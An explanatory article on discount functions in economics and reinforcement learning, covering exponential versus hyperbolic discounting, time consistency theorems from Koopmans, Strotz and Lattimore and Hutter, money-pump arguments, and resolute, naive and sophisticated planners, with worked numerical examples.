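# Exponential Discounting, Time-Inconsistent Preferences and State-Dependent Discount Factors

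## Rewards, discount factors and preferences over time

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend, and computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Both fields usually discount exponentially, which means multiplying a reward by the same fixed number γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts for 90 if it is one step away and 81 if it is two steps away. Exponential discounting can represent some preferences over time but not others, and people disagree about whether the others are mistakes.

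### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and the discount factor γ. At each step the agent is in some state s, picks an action a, collects the reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, however the agent got there. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action. A designer who thinks the past matters has to include the relevant part in the state.

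A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Without γ, this sum can be infinite when the process never ends, and then a policy that earns 2 per step looks no better than one that earns 1. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. For example, a reward of 1 per step sums to 1/(1−γ).

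Everything after the first term is another discounted sum of the same form, starting one step later and multiplied by γ. So if V(s) stands for the best expected sum the agent can get from state s, then

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. An agent that knows V never has to plan the whole future. It compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever they lead.

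A worn machine earns 1 a day for as long as it runs. Its owner can keep running it or send it to a workshop for five days, during which it earns nothing, and get back a machine that earns 2 a day for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the refitted machine is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 on the day it returns, and so 0.9⁵ × 20 ≈ 11.81 on the day the owner decides. Running the worn machine for ever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so refitting it is better. Delaying the refit by a day is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11.81 ≈ 11.63, which is less than refitting it immediately.

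If γ is lowered to 0.85 and nothing about the machine changes, running the old machine becomes the better choice, worth 6.67 against 5.92 for the refit. The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.87.

As a rule of thumb, the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. (At 0.85 it is just under seven days, slightly longer than the stay in the workshop.) Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a reward fifty steps away keeps about 0.5% of its undiscounted value. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that choosing γ in effect imposes a time-scale on the environment, and that this time-scale may be wrong.

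### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight an agent now gives to a reward that arrives after a delay of t steps. The exponential one is

d(t) = γᵗ.

Economists tend to quote a discount rate ρ instead of the factor γ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11% per step. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) show in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that any discount function can be written as a product of one-step factors. In exponential discounting, these factors are all equal.

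The hyperbolic function is

d(t) = 1/(1+kt), with k greater than 0.

The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this form in the 1980s. Its one-step discount factors rise gradually towards 1 as t grows, so an agent that discounts this way cares a good deal about a one-day delay tomorrow but hardly at all about one a year from now.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler stand-in with much the same character:

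d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βγᵗ for every later step, with β between 0 and 1.

The formula reduces every delayed reward by one extra factor, β, in addition to discounting it exponentially. (Economists write δ instead of γ.) Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next. Jon Elster applied it to individual choice in 1979, and David Laibson's work on saving made it popular with economists in the 1990s.

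With the parameters below, all three functions take off about a tenth for the first step. They part company afterwards.

| Delay in steps | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1/9) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.9, γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.643 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.474 | 0.814 |
| 30 | 0.0424 | 0.231 | 0.666 |
| 31 | 0.0382 | 0.225 | 0.659 |
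| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.083 | 0.329 |

The rows for 30 and 31 steps are based on an example from Frederick and colleagues. Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If a step is a day and reward is money, the hyperbolic weights produce this pattern. Under them, $110 tomorrow is worth $99, less than $100 now, but $110 in 31 days is worth $24.75, more than the $23.08 for $100 in 30 days. The quasi-hyperbolic weights produce the same pattern. Under the exponential weights, the $100 is worth more both times, at $100 compared with $99 and $4.24 compared with $4.20. A different γ might make the $110 worth more both times, but no γ can produce the reversal, because both choices depend on whether 110γ is more than 100.

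### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

The person stated both preferences in the $100 and $110 example in a single sitting, so the pattern doesn't show that she changed her mind. Nobody has waited a month to see whether she will in fact abandon the $110. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that bear on that question, all defined over dated payments.

Suppose that on 1 March someone would rather have $105 in a week than $100 on the spot.

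Her preferences are stationary if, on 1 March, she would also rather have $105 on 5 April than $100 on 29 March. Both payments come four weeks later than before, but she still judges them on 1 March.

They are time-invariant if, on 29 March, she is offered $100 immediately or $105 in a week and again chooses to wait. The day of choice has moved along with the payments, so the delays are the same as before.

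Time consistency concerns how a person ranks the same two payments on two different dates. If a time-consistent person prefers, on 1 March, to receive $105 on 5 April rather than $100 on 29 March, then on 29 March she still prefers to wait for the $105, provided she has learned nothing new in between.

Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose her preferences are time-invariant and stationary. She was willing to wait a week on 1 March, so by time invariance she is also willing to wait a week on 29 March, which means she chooses the $105 paid on 5 April. By stationarity, she already preferred that payment on 1 March. Her preference between the two payments is the same on both dates, so it is time-consistent.

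Much of the confusion comes from assuming time invariance, which most of the literature does, according to Halevy. Under this assumption, stationarity and time consistency are equivalent, so a researcher can test one and report on the other. Without it, either can hold without the other. Frederick and colleagues describe a person who discounts at a constant rate today and at a different constant rate tomorrow. The owner of the worn machine, for example, could book the workshop on Monday for Tuesday, with γ = 0.9, and then cancel on Tuesday, with γ = 0.85. The owner's preferences are stationary on each day but inconsistent across the two days.

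Preferences that are time consistent but not stationary are just as easy to find. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none, because a person may care about particular dates. Someone who wants wine on day 10 can violate stationarity without ever disagreeing with her later self about day 10. The economists Millner and Heal (2018) draw the same three-way distinction and suggest that empirical tests of household behaviour have defined time consistency too restrictively.

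An agent with one fixed γ has all three properties. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential guarantees time consistency.

### From Samuelson to reinforcement learning

In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae established choice over time as a separate subject. He explained such choices by people's wish to leave something to their heirs, their self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure. Paul Samuelson replaced these factors with a single number in *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937).

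Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains that Samuelson's aim in the article was not to study discounting but to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from each level of income, on a scale where the differences between levels are meaningful. He proposed giving the person a sum of money, letting whatever she hasn't yet spent earn interest at a rate r, and observing how she spreads her spending over time. He assumed that she maximises the total of U(x)e^(−πt) over time, where x is her rate of spending at time t, U is the satisfaction it brings and π is her discount rate. (In this continuous version, e^(−π) corresponds to γ.) Under the best plan, the extra satisfaction from a little more spending at time t must equal a constant times e^((π−r)t). Since the observer can see how much she spends at each t, he can work out the extra satisfaction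 at each level of spending, and from that the whole function U.

The calculation needs a discount rate that behaves simply, and Samuelson chose a constant one "for simplicity". He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and he disavowed any connection between his "utility" and welfare. He offered the formula neither as a finding about behaviour nor as a standard for it. He also noticed that a person who replans later, discounting afresh from the new date, will make the same decisions she would have made at the start, a property now called time consistency.

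Economists nevertheless adopted the model quickly. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research had yet shown the model to be valid. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of axioms, which gave it an authority he had not claimed for it.

The MDP had a more practical origin in Bellman's 1957 model, which arose from a problem about replacing equipment, according to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019). Bellman's general method, dynamic programming, breaks a long decision problem into linked one-step problems. With a constant discount factor, the same equation links them at every date, so the solver needs only one value for each state. Reinforcement learning inherited the MDP and its fixed γ. Pitis describes the motive as practical, since researchers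 wanted precise theorems and compact descriptions of tasks. The choice has worked well for games and other well-defined tasks, but Pitis adds that nobody had established that fixed discounting suits general-purpose use, such as modelling what people want.

### Goal, world or method

That gap matters more in light of the reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. That statement includes no discount factor. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out which axioms a preference must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, and its precise version of the hypothesis adds a discount factor that can vary from one transition to another.

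The discount factor γ could describe the agent's preferences, its environment or neither. The formal definition of an MDP lists γ alongside the reward function, which describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and the transition probabilities, which describe its environment. In practice, engineers often treat γ as a setting to tune until training goes well.

In the worn machine example, it matters why the discount factor is 0.9. The owner may care a tenth less about each further day, so that 0.9 expresses a preference. Or there may be a one-in-ten chance each day that the factory closes for good, which makes 0.9 a forecast that could be proved wrong using the factory's records. Or perhaps a programmer chose 0.9 because the learning algorithm was steadier with it than with 0.99. If the programmer later lowers it to 0.85 to make training smoother still, the plan will no longer include the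 refit, even though nobody decided against it.

Five answers are in play:

- γ belongs to the goal and should be constant, because an agent that weighs delay in any other way will overturn its own plans.
- The goal can come with any discount function, hyperbolic ones included, since preferences that change with time are still the agent's preferences.
- γ belongs to the world, as the chance that the agent survives, or the task continues, for one more step.
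- γ belongs to the method: it keeps sums finite and learning stable, while the real aim is reward over the long run.
- γ belongs to the goal but need not be one number, and a factor Γ(s,a) that depends on the state and the action can express reasonable preferences that a fixed one cannot.

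## The case for a constant discount factor

There are two main arguments for the view that a rational agent uses one constant γ. Tjalling Koopmans looked at how a person ranks whole futures on a single day. Robert Strotz asked whether she will still want to carry out her plan when the time comes. Both arrive at exponential discounting, but from different premises, so an objection to one need not apply to the other.

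### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied rankings of "programs", which are endless sequences of consumption (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) with one entry per period. He assumed that the ranking is continuous, that the first period can make a difference to it, that a best and a worst program exist, and that consumption in one period does not alter preferences about the others. His remaining axiom is stationarity. Put the same first period, α, in front of two programs, so that everything else in both comes one period later, and their order stays the same:

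(α, x₁, x₂, …) is better than (α, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when (x₁, x₂, …) is better than (y₁, y₂, …).

This extends stationarity from single dated payments to whole futures.

Koopmans derived impatience, at least for broad classes of programs, rather than assuming it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces the result to the axiom that the first period matters. For every period to matter, later ones must be given less weight. Without discounting, a planner could justify starving the first generation for tiny gains to every later one, because infinitely many tiny gains outweigh any single loss.

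His proof had gaps. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that he never stated which programs the ranking covers, and that his axioms force utility to be bounded, which he had not foreseen. They repair both faults. In their version, a person ranks programs by

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

with a single γ between 0 and 1, exactly when her ranking is stationary, sensitive to the first period and continuous in a weak sense, when her trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later ones, and when two further conditions keep the sum finite.

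Stationarity makes γ constant. It extends the condition on trade-offs from the first two periods to all the rest, and that condition lets us write the value of a program as a sum of separate terms, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …. If we put the same first period in front of every program, what was in period 1 moves to period 2, and so on, so the part of the value that still varies is v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + …. By stationarity, this sum must rank programs as the original does. Two sums of this kind agree on every ranking only if one is a fixed multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So v₂ = γv₁, v₃ = γv₂, and so on, with the same γ at every step.

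Koopmans's axioms apply to one ranking at one moment, so they do not limit tomorrow's ranking. The owner of the worn machine used a discount factor of 0.9 on Monday and 0.85 on Tuesday, satisfying the axioms on both days, and still cancelled the workshop.

### Strotz's planner

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. He gives each future date a weight, λ, that depends only on how far off the date is. Under his best plan, λ(t) multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption at date t is the same for every t, since otherwise he could gain by moving consumption between dates.

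If a person replans at a later date τ, date t is only t − τ away, so its weight is λ(t − τ). The old plan is still the best only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at both distances. This has to hold for every τ, so λ(t) must equal kᵗ for some constant k.

In Strotz's three-year example, a man plans in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958, using the weights λ(1) and λ(2). In 1957, the weights for those two years become λ(0) and λ(1). He will keep to his plan if λ(2)/λ(1) equals λ(1)/λ(0), which means that the second year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion as the first.

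Strotz supposed that most people begin life overvaluing the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

### A proof with two rewards

Strotz took it for granted that weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop that assumption and let the agent weigh the future differently at every age. Write wₖ(t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward arriving at step t. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the weights of any two steps pick out the same best actions from then on. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this happens exactly when each later set of weights is a rescaled copy of the first:

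wₖ(t) = αₖ w₁(t) for every t from k onwards,

where αₖ is a positive number that may differ from one k to the next.

One direction is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy remains the best. The other direction needs only an environment with a single choice in it:

1. At step k the agent must choose between a reward r that arrives at step s and a reward r′ that arrives at a later step s′. It earns nothing else.
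2. Looking ahead from step 1, the agent plans to take the later reward if r′/r is greater than w₁(s)/w₁(s′). This ratio of weights works like an exchange rate between the two dates.
3. When it comes to choose, it applies the exchange rate wₖ(s)/wₖ(s′).
4. If the two rates differ, pick rewards whose ratio r′/r lies between them. The agent will then plan one thing and do the other.
5. So a time-consistent agent must have the same exchange rate at step k as at step 1. The argument works for any pair of later dates, which means that all the weights at step k are proportional to the weights at step 1.

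A hyperbolic agent with weights 1/(1 + delay) can choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 3 and 0.9 at step 4. At step 1 it values them at 0.6/3 = 0.2 and 0.9/4 = 0.225, so it plans to wait for the larger one. At step 3 it values them at 0.6 and 0.9/2 = 0.45, so it takes the smaller one. Its choice reverses because the weight on step 3 relative to step 4 has risen from 4/3 to 2, and the ratio of the two rewards, 1.5, lies between those values.

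Exponential discounting follows once time invariance comes back in. If only delay matters, then a reward at step t + 1 has the same weight at step 2 as a reward at step t has at step 1, so w₂(t + 1) = w₁(t). By the theorem, w₂(t + 1) also equals α₂w₁(t + 1). Putting the two together,

w₁(t + 1) = w₁(t)/α₂.

Each weight is the previous one multiplied by γ = 1/α₂, so the weights are proportional to γᵗ. This is the discrete-time version of Strotz's result, and it also covers stochastic environments, which Strotz had left out.

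### The agent that always waits

An example from Lattimore and Hutter illustrates how much harm inconsistency can do. At each step, an agent can either wait or stop and collect a reward, after which it earns nothing more. The reward is (t+1)/(t+2) if the agent waits t steps before stopping, so it is 1/2 for stopping immediately, 2/3 after one step and 3/4 after two.

Suppose the agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. It compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait, intending to stop then. One step later it could take the 2/3 immediately, but a reward of 3/4 is now within its horizon, so it waits again. Because the next reward is always slightly larger than the present one, the agent waits forever and collects nothing.

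An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values a plan to wait t steps at γᵗ(t+1)/(t+2):

| Steps waited | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.6000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.5832 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.5468 |

An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 plans to stop after two steps. When it gets there, it compares 0.75 for stopping now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting one more step, and it stops as planned.

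This is stronger evidence against inconsistency than a change of plan would be. When someone changes her plan, we can argue about whether her earlier or later preference should win. Here neither wins, because at every step, stopping would have been better than what actually happens, judged by the agent's weights at that step.

The example depends on a larger reward always being available slightly later. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems seem rare in practice, presumably because few games have this reward structure.

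Slight inconsistency also does only slight harm. Define the agent's regret as what it loses, judged by its weights at step 1, by following its current weights at every step instead of keeping to its first plan. Let D(j,k) be the total difference between the weights of steps j and k, added up over the dates still ahead of both. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + D(1,t) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1,t),

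where t is the step at which the first plan has an expected value of at most ε left to collect. For the comparison to make sense, the weights have to be on a common scale, which for an exponential agent means giving the reward at date t the weight γᵗ whatever the present date is. All the differences are then zero.

An agent with γ = 0.9 that ignores everything 50 or more steps ahead is technically inconsistent, but the bound on its regret is only about 1% of the most it could ever collect. Rounding errors in γ are harmless for the same reason. For the agent that looks only two steps ahead, neighbouring sets of weights differ by 1, which is more than the 2/3 it expected to gain, so the bound is uninformative. A better proof couldn't shrink the bound by much, because Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret nearly reaches it.

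### Consistent without a constant factor

The theorem alone does not single out exponential discounting. Suppose the lease on the factory with the worn machine ends on a known date, and the owner gives weight 1 to each day's earnings until then and weight 0 to anything later. No constant discount factor γ produces these weights, but she is time-consistent because her weights for given dates never change. With 30 days left she should send the machine to the workshop, since 25 days at 2 a day earns more than 30 days at 1. With 8 days left she should not, since 3 days at 2 a day earns less than 8 days at 1. She can plan for both cases on the first day and will never want to change the plan.

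Her preferences are not time-invariant, because they depend on the date as well as the delay. Any schedule that ties weights to dates is consistent in the same way, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a reason to allow such schedules in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. People generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and an agent might reasonably do the same. For example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)), about half of the remaining weight at step t falls on the next t steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

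That freedom has a drawback when the agent must learn about its environment as it acts. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy with these weights can reduce its average shortfall from the best possible value to zero in every deterministic, computable environment. Such a policy exists with exponential weights, although no computer could run it.

So Strotz's argument depends on time invariance as well as time consistency, and Halevy's three-way result shows why. If a time-invariant person would wait a week for $105 rather than take $100 today, she would make the same choice if offered it in four weeks. If she is also time-consistent, she already prefers today to wait when that later choice comes, so her preferences are stationary. Millner and Heal extend the result to infinite consumption streams, which Koopmans studied.

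Schwarz (2017), in *Time consistency and stationarity*, thinks that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. In his example, someone who dislikes having wine two days running may want a glass today but not on day 10, because she expects to have one on day 9. She keeps to this plan, yet she violates time invariance, which compares today's wine with wine on day 10 and ignores what she drank in between. According to Schwarz, Halevy's definition therefore assumes that the value of a payment does not depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy says he imposes no such restriction.

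This objection counts against Koopmans, whose axioms apply directly to consumption. It is much weaker against the theorem about weights, because Lattimore and Hutter discount rewards, which can depend on the past. In one of their examples, a diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. The second pizza earns a smaller reward, and the diner can still discount all rewards by the same γ.

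*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) classifies these cases by what happens to the Bellman equation. In its notation, D(s,t) is the factor that an agent at time s applies to a payoff at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s,t) = D(s,u)D(u,t) for every u between s and t, so that discounting in two stages gives the same result as discounting all at once. It is time-homogeneous if D(s,t) depends only on the delay t − s. Under mild conditions, the two properties together imply exponential discounting.

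Time homogeneity is time invariance applied to the weights. Multiplicativity amounts to the rescaling condition because it makes D(u,t) equal to D(s,t)/D(s,u), so the weights at time u are the weights at time s divided by the single number D(s,u). Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay) are not multiplicative, since the weight for a two-period delay is 1/3, while the product of two one-period weights is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

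| Multiplicative? | Time-homogeneous? | Example | Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | γ = 0.9 on every day | Holds, with one value per state |
| Yes | No | A lease that ends on a known date | Holds, but values depend on the date |
| No | Yes | Hyperbolic discounting | Fails |
| No | No | γ = 0.9 on Monday, 0.85 from Tuesday | Fails |

Some problems can still be solved when the Bellman equation fails. Ko and Huh train policies without it by simulating many possible futures and measuring how a small change in the present state would affect the discounted total. In their tests with non-exponential discounting, this was more accurate than methods that rely on the equation. Avoiding computational difficulty is therefore a weaker reason to choose a constant γ than it used to be.

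### The money pump

Economists also argue that time-inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose a woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 1/9, as in the $100 and $110 example, and someone owes her $100 in 30 days. A trader offers to replace it with $110 in 31 days, for a fee of $1 today. The swap is worth $1.67 to her, so she accepts. On day 30, the trader offers her $100 immediately for the $110 due the next day, for a fee of 50 cents. The $110 is now worth only $99 to her, so she accepts again. She ends up with the $100 she was originally owed on day 30 but has paid $1.50 in fees, and the trader can repeat the scheme the next month.

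Economists call such a series of trades a money pump or a Dutch book. It doesn't work on an exponential discounter, because she prefers the same payment on both dates. The philosophical paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* credits the threat of money pumps with much of the authority that exponential discounting gained after Strotz and Koopmans.

The paper also stresses that non-stationary preferences are not enough for the money pump to work; preferences must actually change over time. If the woman still wants the $110 on day 30, she has paid $1 for an exchange she is happy with, and the trader has no second sale to make.

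The argument also assumes that she doesn't foresee the change. A sophisticated agent, one that foresees its own changes, would realize on day 0 that it will trade back, and would refuse to pay the first dollar. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with his later self, provided the person takes the conflict into account when planning.

Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* describes a standard that strengthens this reply. An exploitation argument is supposed to show that a bookie could profit from the agent without knowing anything the agent doesn't know. Here the trader knows what the agent will want on day 30. If she knows it too, she refuses the first trade. If she doesn't, the trader profits from her ignorance about herself, which is a different fault from hyperbolic discounting.

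The sophisticated woman keeps her $1.50 because she foresees her later preferences, but she still gets $100 on day 30 when, on day 0, she would rather have had $110 on day 31. Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated version of the two-step agent collects a reward in the waiting game but can settle for 2/3. The money pump is therefore a good argument for knowing one's future preferences, but not for having exponential preferences in particular.

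Competition makes a money pump even harder to operate. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive markets without transaction costs, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is almost always impossible. With transaction costs, such trades become plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour. A 2007 version of the paper adds that a monopolist could exploit some consumers who are protected under competition, where rival traders would bid away the profit. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find that consumers with changing tastes are in general open to exploitation. Under certain conditions, however, their naive and sophisticated plans coincide, and they then behave exactly like someone whose tastes never change.

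The size of the departure from a constant discount factor also matters. The paper on temporal neutrality gives the example of someone who discounts by 5% at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99%. A trader could exploit her in principle, but it is hard to imagine a world where anyone would be ready to. The regret bound supports the same conclusion without assuming a trader, since such small differences in weights can cause her only very small losses.

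### From neutrality to a constant factor

The same paper argues for exponential discounting without relying on exploitation. It starts from temporal neutrality, the old philosophical view that an event's position in time should not in itself affect how much it matters. That position can be whether the event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, or its calendar date, which does not. If it should make no difference where "now" falls, preferences between two dated rewards should stay the same as the dates approach, which is time consistency. If the calendar date should make no difference, preferences should be time-invariant. By Halevy's result, preferences that meet both conditions are stationary, and with the usual axioms of utility theory, stationarity gives exponential discounting.

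People can care about birthdays and deadlines and still be neutral about dates. Strotz had already put such concerns into the value of the event rather than the discount function. A man who wants champagne on his birthday values birthday champagne more than ordinary champagne. Neutrality about "now" is open to a more serious objection, because people's tastes change, often quite reasonably. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream has no duty to go on choosing it. The paper concedes that exponential discounting may therefore be a standard only for people whose preferences are stable.

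Even for them, the argument determines the shape of the discount function but not the value of γ. A person can discount steeply or not at all and still satisfy both kinds of neutrality. Philosophers in this tradition, such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, went further and held that a good is worth no less merely because it comes later. If they are right, γ must be 1, and an agent with no last day again faces sums that can be infinite.

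## The case for treating changing preferences as real preferences

Theories of rational choice do not usually prescribe what people should want. Two people who want different things may be in conflict without either being irrational, and the same could be true of one person on two different dates. On this view, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting describe preferences like any others. The theorist's job is to work out what an agent with such preferences will do, given that its later preferences will conflict with its current ones.

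### Does rationality require a constant factor?

The philosopher Craig Callender thinks that non-exponential discounting is often rational, but he has built the case for exponential discounting more carefully than most of its supporters. Callender (2018), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, combines a non-arbitrariness assumption with a dominance argument. Non-arbitrariness means that a difference with no bearing on value should not affect preferences, and it seems arbitrary to mind a day's delay more if it falls this week than if it falls next month. Dominance arguments, such as the money pump, are objections to preferences that leave someone worse off for certain. Callender shows that the two together imply exponential discounting, but he considers the case deeply flawed.

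One difficulty is that the standard concerns "pure" time preference, wanting something sooner merely because it is sooner. Much impatience is impure. Someone may want her money today because the payer could go bankrupt or her tastes could change. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, a reply to Callender, singles out two assumptions he questions: that pure and impure preferences separate cleanly, and that a theory of discounting can ignore how people discount the past. If pure and impure preferences don't separate cleanly, we can't tell from someone's choices whether she has violated the standard. That is a good reason not to accuse her of irrationality, but a weaker reason to drop the standard, which could be correct even if nobody can check who meets it.

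Callender also derived exponential discounting from temporal neutrality, but he contests the derivation in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023).

Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, accepts Callender's conclusion that it can be rational to discount non-exponentially, but only if it is rational to discount at all. He takes the correct standard to be no discounting, which makes exponential and hyperbolic discounters both wrong. This is awkward for defenders of a constant γ below 1, who have to explain why a preference for the present is rationally permissible but only if it is exponential.

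It may be rational to care less about your distant future because less of you will be around to have it. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) considers this appeal to personal identity roughly the best justification for discounting, but argues that its standard version supports only an exploitable kind. On that version, you have reason to care about a future self because of both psychological connectedness (direct links, such as memories) and psychological continuity (overlapping chains of such links). Suppose connectedness fades by a tenth each year while continuity stays complete, and each supplies half of the concern. The weight on year t is then ½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½. The discounting is exploitable because its one-step factors start at 0.95 and rise towards 1, much as hyperbolic ones do. But the threat of exploitation does little to show that such discounting is irrational in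 someone who foresees her own changes.

### The gym membership

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how to infer what people value from what they do. They give an example in which an agent's choice depends on whether it foresees that its preferences will change. The agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys, it can either exercise at the next step, for −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for 30, or go home without exercising. It discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1+t), so rewards at the first three steps have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

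At the start, the three possible courses are worth:

- buy, exercise and enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- buy and go home: −1
- go home immediately: 0

Once the agent has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the remaining courses are worth:

- exercise and enjoy: −16 + 30/2 = −1
- go home: 0

The agent has learned nothing new, but it no longer wants to exercise. Exercising is worthwhile only if the ratio of the weight on the benefits to the weight on the effort is above 16/30, or about 0.53. That ratio falls from 2/3 at the start to 1/2 at the gym.

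An exponential agent applies the same discount factor, γ, when deciding whether to buy a membership and when deciding whether to exercise, so it never buys one that it won't use. If γ is above about 0.59, it buys the membership and exercises. Otherwise it stays at home.

What a hyperbolic agent does depends on how it handles the disagreement:

| Agent | How it chooses | What it does | Value at the start |
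|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that was best at the start | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Makes the best plan afresh at each step and takes its first action | Buys and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the best action given what it will really do later | Goes home immediately | 0 |

We can find the sophisticated agent's choice by working backwards. At the gym it would go home, so buying a membership leads to −1, and it does better not to buy. Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist for any discount function, provided the task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. With exponential discounting, all three are the optimal policy.

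A resolute agent may have to keep track of the time as well as the state, because it can take different actions in the same state. Suppose some episodes begin inside the gym, with the membership already paid for. A resolute agent that starts there goes home, because exercising is worth −1. If it arrives after buying the membership, it exercises, because its original weights make the rest of the plan worth −8 + 10 = 2.

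### Why the first plan should win

The resolute agent does best when judged by the weights it has at the start. But the agent at the gym, which has to do the exercise, disagrees with those weights. If both sets of preferences are real, we need a reason to side with the earlier set, and coming first is not obviously a reason. Arguing that the agent judges more calmly from a distance amounts to calling its later preferences a kind of error, which this view denies.

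A sophisticated agent can commit itself to a plan without changing its later preferences. Suppose that when it buys the membership, it can also sign a contract to pay a penalty of 2 if it fails to exercise. At the gym, going home is now worth −2 and exercising −1, so it exercises. It never pays the penalty, and the plan is again worth 1 at the start. At the gym, however, it would still rather be free of the contract, because going home would then be worth 0.

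Strotz recommended commitments of this kind where they are available, and otherwise thought a person should choose the best of the plans he will actually follow. Under this second rule, which is the sophisticated agent's, neither point of view has authority over the other, and each set of preferences determines the actions taken while the person holds them.

### A game between successive selves

Economists turned Strotz's rule into a game with one player for each time step. Each player is the same person at a different date, who chooses only that date's action and judges the whole future by that date's weights. A policy is an equilibrium if no player wants to depart from it when the others follow it. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy would never produce, so game theorists call it a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

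In Phelps and Pollak's model, the players are generations, and each wants later ones to save more than they will. In a separate 1968 paper, Pollak corrected and extended Strotz's analysis of consistent planning by one person.

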